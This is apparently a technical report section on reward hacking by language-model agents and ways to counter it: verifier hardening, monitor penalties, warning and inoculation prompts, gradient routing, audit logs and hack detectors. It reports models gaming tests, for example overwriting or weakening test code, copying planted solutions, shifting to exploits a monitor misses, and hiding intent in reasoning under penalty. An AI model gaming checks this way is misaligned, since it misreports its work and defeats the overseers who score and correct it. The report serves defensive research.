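The objection applies more strongly to some repairs than others. Adding a test for each new trick could go on forever, but moving the grader to a sandbox that the agent can't reach blocks every exploit that depends on changing the grader's files, including those nobody has thought of. Even if patching can never be finished, such repairs can leave an agent with far fewer ways to cheat, and honest work may then be the easiest way to earn the reward.

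### Penalising hacks that a monitor catches

Developers can also try to change what the model learns from a flawed verifier. The simplest method is to have a monitor read each attempt and to remove or reduce the reward when the monitor detects a hack.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared penalties with other methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one environment, the model could overwrite the tests for its code. In the other, it held medical conversations and earned part of its reward for flattering the user. The best methods performed about as well as training in an environment that could not be hacked, with no significant increase in hacking. But results varied between runs, and imperfect monitors remained a problem.

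In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that missed some kinds of cheating. They trained the larger Qwen3-8B on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The model returns both its solution and the code that tests it, so it can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every replaced test but missed all the other hacks.

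Without any countermeasure, the model learned to replace the test in most attempts. A penalty stopped it from replacing the test, but it deleted the rule instead in about 26% of attempts, and the monitor detected none of this hacking. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

This result also suggests that partial hardening can shift hacking to other exploits. Penalizing replaced tests affects the reward much as a patch that blocks them would, and in this experiment the model moved to an exploit that remained. Hacking still became less common overall. The researchers had first trained the model on examples that included hacks, so it already used all three kinds occasionally, and they chose a monitor that would fail in this way. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the same shift would happen with a real monitor or a hardened verifier.

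Penalties can also make hacks harder to detect. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" in its written reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent. OpenAI recommends against putting strong pressure on that reasoning. A repaired verifier avoids this problem because it scores only the work.

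### Prompts that forbid hacking, and prompts that permit it

A prompt is the easiest countermeasure to apply. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* tested five levels of instruction on 89 tasks, each with a planted folder containing the solution and the tests. The table shows how often each model accessed the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
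|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the models, a general warning roughly halved the rate, and naming the forbidden files cut it to nearly zero. Gemini's rate rose with the general warning, but each figure comes from one run per task, so a rise of that size could be chance. In one run, Gemini judged that copying the planted solution was legitimate problem-solving rather than an exploit. The strictest instruction prohibited reading the folder's contents, but GLM-5.2 reasoned that it could still run the files.

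The general warning is the realistic case, because a developer who knew about the exploit could fix it instead of describing it in a warning. With the general warning, every model still accessed the files in more than a tenth of runs. Warnings are therefore useful alongside a hardened verifier but are a poor replacement for one.

Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach. During training, the prompt permits the hack, and the developer removes that permission once training ends. The aim is for the model to connect hacking with the permission and to stop when it is gone. In the Anthropic study, this prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, but the hacking itself continued. In the number puzzle, Ward and colleagues found that it reduced hacking after training but did not eliminate it. In a version of the puzzle where only half the prompts could be hacked, it did as well as their own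 method.

### Gradient routing

Ward and colleagues' own method confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a part of the network that they can later delete. It works like this:

1. Add two sets of new neurons to the model, a "retain" set and a "forget" set.
2. Let the model attempt the tasks with both sets switched on, and leave the rewards unchanged.
3. If the monitor flags an attempt, update only the forget set. Otherwise, update both.
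4. Alongside this, train the model on separate tasks that can't be hacked, with only the retain set switched on.
5. After training, delete the forget set.

The monitor decides where the model stores a lesson but has no effect on the reward, so evading the monitor earns nothing extra.

In the number puzzle, the model hacked in up to 38% of attempts while both sets were switched on. Deleting the forget set brought all kinds of hacking close to zero, including those the monitor could not detect. On a version of the puzzle that could not be hacked, the resulting model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. The researchers also trained a model without routing, updating both sets on every attempt. After they deleted its forget set, this model solved about as many problems but still hacked in about 22% of attempts. That rate was already well below the rate with no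 countermeasure, so routing seems to account for only the remaining drop from 22% to near zero, and for none of the gain in problems solved.

The undetectable hacks may have disappeared partly because the model was already earning the reward by replacing the test, so it had little to gain from other hacks. A patch that blocks test replacement would give it more to gain from them, so routing and hardening may interfere with each other. Nobody has tested the two together.

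In a larger experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded runs from Terminal Wrench. Half of the runs contained hacks, and only a fifth of those were labelled. The researchers tested the resulting models on 99 other hackable tasks, with a prompt telling them to hack. The model trained with routing never hacked, while one trained only on honest runs did so roughly 30% of the time. Without that prompt, most of the methods had low hacking rates and routing had no clear advantage. The comparison used one training run per method. Refusing to hack on request also isn't always desirable, because a model that refuses would be useless as the attacker in a hardening loop.

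Routing can fail if the model hacks in every attempt, because it then has no honest work to learn from. It can also delete useful skills that ended up in the forget set. The reinforcement learning experiments used simple rules as monitors and single-response tasks, so the results may not carry over to long agent tasks with AI monitors.

None of these methods can replace hardening for a benchmark, because its maintainers can't control how other developers train their models. A verifier that accepts hacks will misstate any model's score. In their own training runs, developers can use penalties, prompts and routing to reduce the harm from exploits that hardening missed. Penalties and routing need a monitor that catches some hacks, and confirmed exploits from a hardening loop would be good examples for building one.

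### Different agents on the same tests

How often an agent exploits a weak verifier also depends on the agent. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December that compares models on 17 safety benchmarks, one of them for reward hacking. The company reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the lowest hacking rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, gives rates for individual models over 25 scenarios:

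| Model | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's announcement lists GPT-6 Astra among the best models and gives 0.7% as the lowest rate, while the press report gives 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This difference is tiny compared with the gap between the best and worst models. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it also does private evaluations for AI companies.

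An earlier comparison, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), found a narrower range of exploit rates across 13 models, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its tasks included natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Exploit rates varied sharply with how developers had trained the models after pretraining.

A low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 each accessed the planted files in about a third of the runs that included no warning, but later models from the same companies did well on Gray Swan's scenarios. This may be because the newer models behave better, or because the scenarios gave them less incentive to misbehave.

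In an evaluation, the share of runs in which a hack earns credit is the rate at which the agent attempts hacks multiplied by the rate at which the verifier accepts them. If an agent tries to hack in 5% of runs and the verifier accepts 12% of those attempts, hacks earn credit in 0.6% of runs. If the agent tries in half of its runs, the same verifier gives false credit in 6%. In training, rewarding hacks can make the agent attempt them more often, so a developer who starts with a well-behaved model still needs a sound verifier to keep it that way.

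## Logging and auditing the hardening process

A verifier can change many times during hardening, so a score or reward is hard to interpret unless the developer knows which version produced it. If somebody later finds an exploit in version 7, the developer needs to know which runs version 7 scored to rescore them or remove them from the training data.

An auditor should be able to reconstruct:

- which version of the verifier scored each run
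- every attack, and the verdict on it
- every repair, whether the loop accepted it, and why
- the limits in force, such as the number of attacks per round
- the person or program that approved each change

A verifier's version includes its test scripts, output specification, container image, installed packages and, if it uses an AI judge, the judge's model and prompt. A change to any of these can change the reward for the same work.

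### A record of one round

The table shows an invented record for the first round on the sales task, in which the attacker submits a program that prints twelve memorised totals. The four-character codes stand for hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task and round | Sales totals, round 1 | Where does this record belong? |
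| Verifier before | Version 1: tests 4b1c, container a907, output specification 52de | What did the attacker face? |
| Limits | 15 rounds, 3 attacks per round, 3 repair retries; a reward of 1 counts as success | How hard did the loop search? |
| Attack 1 | Attacker's model and prompt; verifier source visible; reward 1; submission d81f, full run 09ab | What did the attacker try, and can somebody repeat it? |
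| Verdict | Exploit, because the program never opens the sales records; judge's model, prompt and input c3e0 | Who or what called this an exploit, and on what evidence? |
| Repair 1 | Change 77aa, rejected: stored solution 4 prints 1200.0 and failed | Why did the loop reject this repair? |
| Repair 2 | Change e15d, accepted: the review, all 6 stored solutions and a fresh solver passed; attack 1 now earns 0 | What evidence supported this repair? |
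| Approval | Automatic, under version 3 of the acceptance rules; a named maintainer signs before release | Who or what approved the change? |
| Verifier after | Version 2: tests f602, the rest unchanged | What will the next attacker face? |
| Model calls | Tokens and cost of every call, including the judge's and the reviewer's | What did the round cost? |
| Previous record | 18cd | Has anybody altered the history? |

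The files themselves go into separate storage, where the auditor can look them up by hash. Each training or evaluation run needs its own short record of the task, the verifier's hashes, the reward and the hash of the submitted work, so that the developer can find every run that version 1 scored.

Failed attacks need records too, because otherwise an auditor can't distinguish a verifier that survived 45 attacks from one that nobody attacked.

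### What published systems record

In the loop by Zhong and colleagues, the fixer works in a folder managed by git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code. The software tags the starting state and keeps only the changes the fixer commits, so an auditor can compare the task line by line before and after a repair.

Git can also show which commit last changed each line. Zhong and colleagues used this to trace each defence in the final verifier for KernelBench's matrix task to the other tasks it came from. If a defence rejects honest work, a maintainer can use this history to find the attack that prompted it.

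This method covers only the lines that remain in the final verifier. The round 11 correction, which briefly let honest kernels pass again, is not among them, so an auditor would need the full history to discover that a better version had existed.

A verdict is easier to check if it comes with its evidence. In their audit of terminal tasks, Zeng and colleagues had the judge answer 13 yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the agent found an exploit that the verifier then blocked. The judge also wrote a one-sentence summary for a change log and listed up to five steps most relevant to the exploit. A reviewer can start with those steps instead of reading the whole run.

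Rajan stores results in a separate file for each task, and scripts regenerate every published number from those files. The main analyses can be rerun without model calls or containers. He still had the first audit's 127 executed patches and their test logs when he added stricter checks, so he could show that three of the 14 tasks he had called hackable were not. However, outsiders have to ask him for the full code and data.

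Files like these could also help explain why three papers report different numbers of hackable terminal tasks from the same number of hacks, because a reader could compare the lists task by task and see which entries changed.

### How records fail

Rajan also attacked tasks from R2E-Gym, a training set of software repairs. Four of the 16 usable tasks accepted an attacker's patch, but that run had saved only excerpts of the files. On two of the four, the attacker's description of its patch matched the real fix, so the patch may have been correct, but Rajan could not run it to check without the full files. He therefore reports that between two and four tasks (12.5% to 25%) were hackable.

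Another fault affected his audit of the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B. The program that extracted each patch from the run's record left out any new files the agent had created. Correcting this changed only five of the 873 patches he had tested, but a correct patch with a missing file can easily look wrong.

Rebuilding the work from the record and scoring it again can catch such faults. Rajan did this for 147 passing runs on the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard by replaying the agents' recorded actions, and 142 passed again. The other five show that a list of commands doesn't always recreate the original result. Developers should therefore store the files the verifier graded as well as the commands that produced them.

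Records should also identify files by hash. If Rajan's repair program had looked files up by hash, it would have stopped with an error instead of using 19 wrong exploit texts.

Logs should include model outputs as well as the prompt and model name, because the model may not be available later to repeat the call. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) compared six models as detectors of reward hacking, but one of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, became unavailable on the service used before the comparison was finished, so the paper reports that model's results on only 4,602 of 5,021 examples.

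It also helps to log the judge's exact input. In Zeng and colleagues' loop, the judge receives a summary of the attack and at most the last 3,000 characters of the verifier's output, so an auditor who reads the full run may disagree with a verdict because of evidence the judge never received. The fix in that case is to show the judge more, but if the judge misread what it did receive, it needs a better prompt or model.

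Missing cost records can distort a comparison. Zeng and colleagues put the Terminal-Bench loop at $1.45 per task with all its checks and $0.92 without the patch review. Neither figure includes the cost of the reviews, so the patch review costs more than the 53-cent difference suggests.

### Hash-chained logs

A developer might want to remove an embarrassing entry, such as one recording a fix that made the checker reject honest work. An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone edit or delete old ones. Whoever controls the computer may be able to bypass this restriction, so the log also needs a way to reveal edits and deletions.

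A hash chain provides one. The hash for record *n* is

*h<sub>n</sub>* = *H*(*h<sub>n−1</sub>*, *r<sub>n</sub>*),

where *r<sub>n</sub>* is the record, *h<sub>n−1</sub>* is the previous hash, and *H* is a function for which nobody knows a practical way to produce the same output from two different inputs. If the developer edits record 3 in a log of 200, the third hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who kept a copy of the 200th hash can recalculate the chain and find that the result no longer matches.

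A hash chain protects the log only if someone outside the developer's control has a copy of a recent hash. Otherwise the developer can edit a record, recalculate the hashes that follow and present a chain that looks intact. The developer should therefore publish the latest hash, or send it to somebody independent, at regular intervals. Records added since the last hash was shared can still be changed without detection. Git has the same limitation. Each commit's identifier depends on the one before it, but the owner of a repository can rewrite its history.

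A matching hash proves that the records and their order haven't changed since the outsider received the copy, but not that the records were true or complete. A hash chain would have preserved the 19 wrong exploit texts unchanged. A developer could also run the loop ten times and log only the best run.

Some precautions make it harder to omit entries from the log. The software that runs the loop should write the log, and the agents should have no access to it. If the software numbers each run before the run starts, a missing run leaves a gap in the numbering. An auditor can also look for calls missing from the log by comparing it with records the developer doesn't control, such as the model provider's bills.

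### Rerunning stored exploits

After every change to a verifier, the developer should rerun a regression set of exploits that the verifier is supposed to block. The set should also include honest solutions, because a change can cause the verifier to reject them.

The conditions that Zeng and colleagues list for accepting a repair don't include rerunning the attack that prompted it. The next attacker may try a different exploit, so a failed repair could go unnoticed for several rounds. Rerunning the original attack usually takes one run of the verifier and no model calls.

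Exploits that a repair has blocked can start working again. A maintainer may relax a defence because it rejects honest work, or a task may import shared code that replaces the task's own code. Stored attacks allowed Zhong and colleagues to notice that KernelBench's matrix verifier had become easier to hack between rounds 2 and 5.

A stored exploit can also fail for an irrelevant reason, such as a missing package or a renamed folder. To rule this out, the developer can run it on the old, vulnerable version as well. If it succeeds there and fails on the new version, the repair probably works. If it fails on both, the developer needs to check the exploit before drawing a conclusion.

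The Terminal Wrench dataset is a good starting point for a regression set, because Bercovich and colleagues stored the original task definitions with the full record of each attack. But such a set tests only known attacks, which don't change when a verifier is repaired.

### Attacks kept from the fixer

A fixer can block the attacks it has seen without repairing the underlying weakness. In the sales example, it could add a check that rejects any program containing the twelve expected totals. The stored exploit would fail, but a program that stored each total minus one and added one back before printing would still pass. The developer would discover this only by testing an attack that the fixer had not seen.

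Zhong and colleagues kept such a set. Their hinted attacks came from public reports that predated the hardening run, and neither the attackers nor the fixers in the loop received them. On Terminal-Bench, the loop was much less effective against these attacks than against blind ones, so without the withheld set the researchers would have overestimated the repairs.

The developer should split the attacks by underlying idea into a set the fixer sees and a withheld set. A random split would put near-copies of the same trick in both sets, so the withheld attacks would be little harder than the ones the fixer saw. Once the developer has used the result of a withheld attack to choose or improve a repair, that attack belongs with the known ones, and the developer needs a new attack to replace it.

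A developer can publish a hash of the withheld attacks before hardening starts. This keeps the attacks secret while letting the developer show later that they were not chosen to suit the results. The hash doesn't prove that the fixer never saw the attacks, so the log should also record which files each agent could open.

### Auditing runs that have already passed

Stored runs let an auditor look for false acceptances long after the verifier ran. Yao and colleagues used a tool called TestJack to reject 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs. TestJack first builds three copies of the project, one with the agent's patch, one with the reference solution, and one with no fix. If an official test passes on the copy with no fix, passing that test is no evidence that the agent fixed anything.

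An auditing agent then splits the instruction into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover. It also looks for code in the patch that those tests never run, and for signs of cheating such as memorised answers. For each suspected fault, it writes a test to run on the reference and the patch. If an unclear instruction only hints at the requirement, TestJack can report a fault in the instruction without changing the run's verdict.

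The resulting test is logged with the verdict, so anyone who doubts a rejection can check it by rerunning the test, which isn't possible with an AI judge's opinion.

Auditing every run like this is expensive, so Yao and colleagues also built a cheaper version:

1. An agent compares the instruction with the official tests and writes new tests for requirements they miss.
2. TestJack runs the new tests on all the passing runs for the task and rejects those that fail.
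3. It picks one of the remaining runs at random and audits it in full.
4. If the audit finds a fault, TestJack runs the new test on every remaining run. Otherwise it marks the audited run as clean.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no runs remain or the budget is gone.

On three of the five benchmarks, this version found 72.4% of the faulty runs for 15.4% of the cost of a full audit. It works because agents often make the same mistake on the same task, but it can miss faults that occur only in runs it didn't pick. A mistaken test would also do more harm than in a full audit, because TestJack applies it to many runs without reviewing each rejection.

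Tests added later change the scores, so the log should keep both the original and new verdicts, with the verifier version for each. Comparisons between agents are fair only if all of them were scored on the same set of tests.

### Detectors and searches across many runs

A cheaper check is to have a model read the record of each run and rate how likely the run is to be a hack. Quan and colleagues combined parts of eleven public datasets, 92,761 rows in all, into one format for testing such detectors. They tried six inexpensive models on 5,021 examples from six of the datasets. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen honest response, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano, which also flagged 35% of the honest responses, to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash.

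The results were worse on the runs that most resemble those in a hardening log. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of agents using tools over many steps than on the other four datasets, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets also differ in length, format and type of cheating, so tool use may not be the cause. Quan and colleagues left out anything longer than 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and many agent runs are longer than that.

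Training a detector doesn't reliably solve the problem. The researchers held out each of the six datasets in turn, training a small model on the other five and testing it on the one held out. The measure improved on five datasets but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other. A developer should therefore test a detector on labelled runs from the actual environment before relying on it.

Specialised detectors can cost very little to run. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) used a laptop to train a 14-million-parameter network on runs from Terminal Wrench. On tasks it had not seen, the network caught 83% of hacks while flagging 5% of other runs, compared with 71% for an AI judge given similar information. They estimate it costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much per run as the judge. All the runs came from the same three models, though, so the test doesn't show how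 well the network would detect another model's hacks. Detectors also tend to do worse when the agent's reasoning is hidden.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs are hacks, a detector that catches 83% of the hacks and flags 5% of the honest runs will flag 83 hacks and 495 honest runs, so only about one flagged run in seven is a hack. It makes sense to use the detector to choose which runs get a full audit, and to also audit a random sample of unflagged runs to estimate how many hacks it misses.

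Other tools search a whole collection of runs for patterns that are hard to see in any single run. According to Zhong and colleagues, Hodoscope compares how often behaviours occur in different groups of runs and shows the unusual ones to a person. It exposed a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a coding benchmark, where answers had leaked through the project's version history. Meerkat, which groups similar runs and has an agent search them, found reward hacking and cheating by developers across nine benchmarks. A pattern that turns up in many runs is a good starting point for the attacker in a hardening loop, though neither tool repairs a verifier.

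### Outside audits

Developers benefit from finding that their verifiers are sound, so someone else should check the evidence. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard allows some outside checking by requiring a record of the agent's actions for every passing trial. Rajan found the four wrong solutions on Terminal-Bench 2 by replaying such records, and he wrote a grader fix for each.

Terminal-Bench also audits its own tasks. According to Zhong and colleagues, an agent attacked each task once in the 2.0 audit, and people reviewed the results. Terminal-Bench later used an early version of the hardening loop, but this doesn't certify that a task is secure, and an outsider still needs the log to know how thorough the search was.

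An outside auditor can propose fixes as well as report problems. After finding nine hackable tasks in DeepSWE, Rajan sent its maintainers a proposed change for each, with a test that accepts the reference solution and rejects the exploit. The maintainers can run the test, so they don't have to trust his judgment or his AI reviewers.

For a private training environment, the auditor needs access to the stored files. In a practical audit, the auditor would choose rounds at random, use the logged hashes to rebuild the verifier for each, and rerun the attacks and honest solutions to see whether the rewards match the log. If 59 randomly chosen rounds all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the logged rounds are wrong. To check for rounds missing from the log, the auditor also needs the training system's own list of jobs, which usually means working inside the company.

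Publishing the full log would make auditing easier, but the log is also a detailed guide to attacking the verifier, and future models may learn from it. Zhong and colleagues released their exploits because they judged that this would add little to what attackers could already do. Publishing is riskier for a developer with unrepaired tasks or a withheld attack set. Such a developer could publish the hashes, the limits and the success rates, and give the exploits only to auditors until the repairs are in place.
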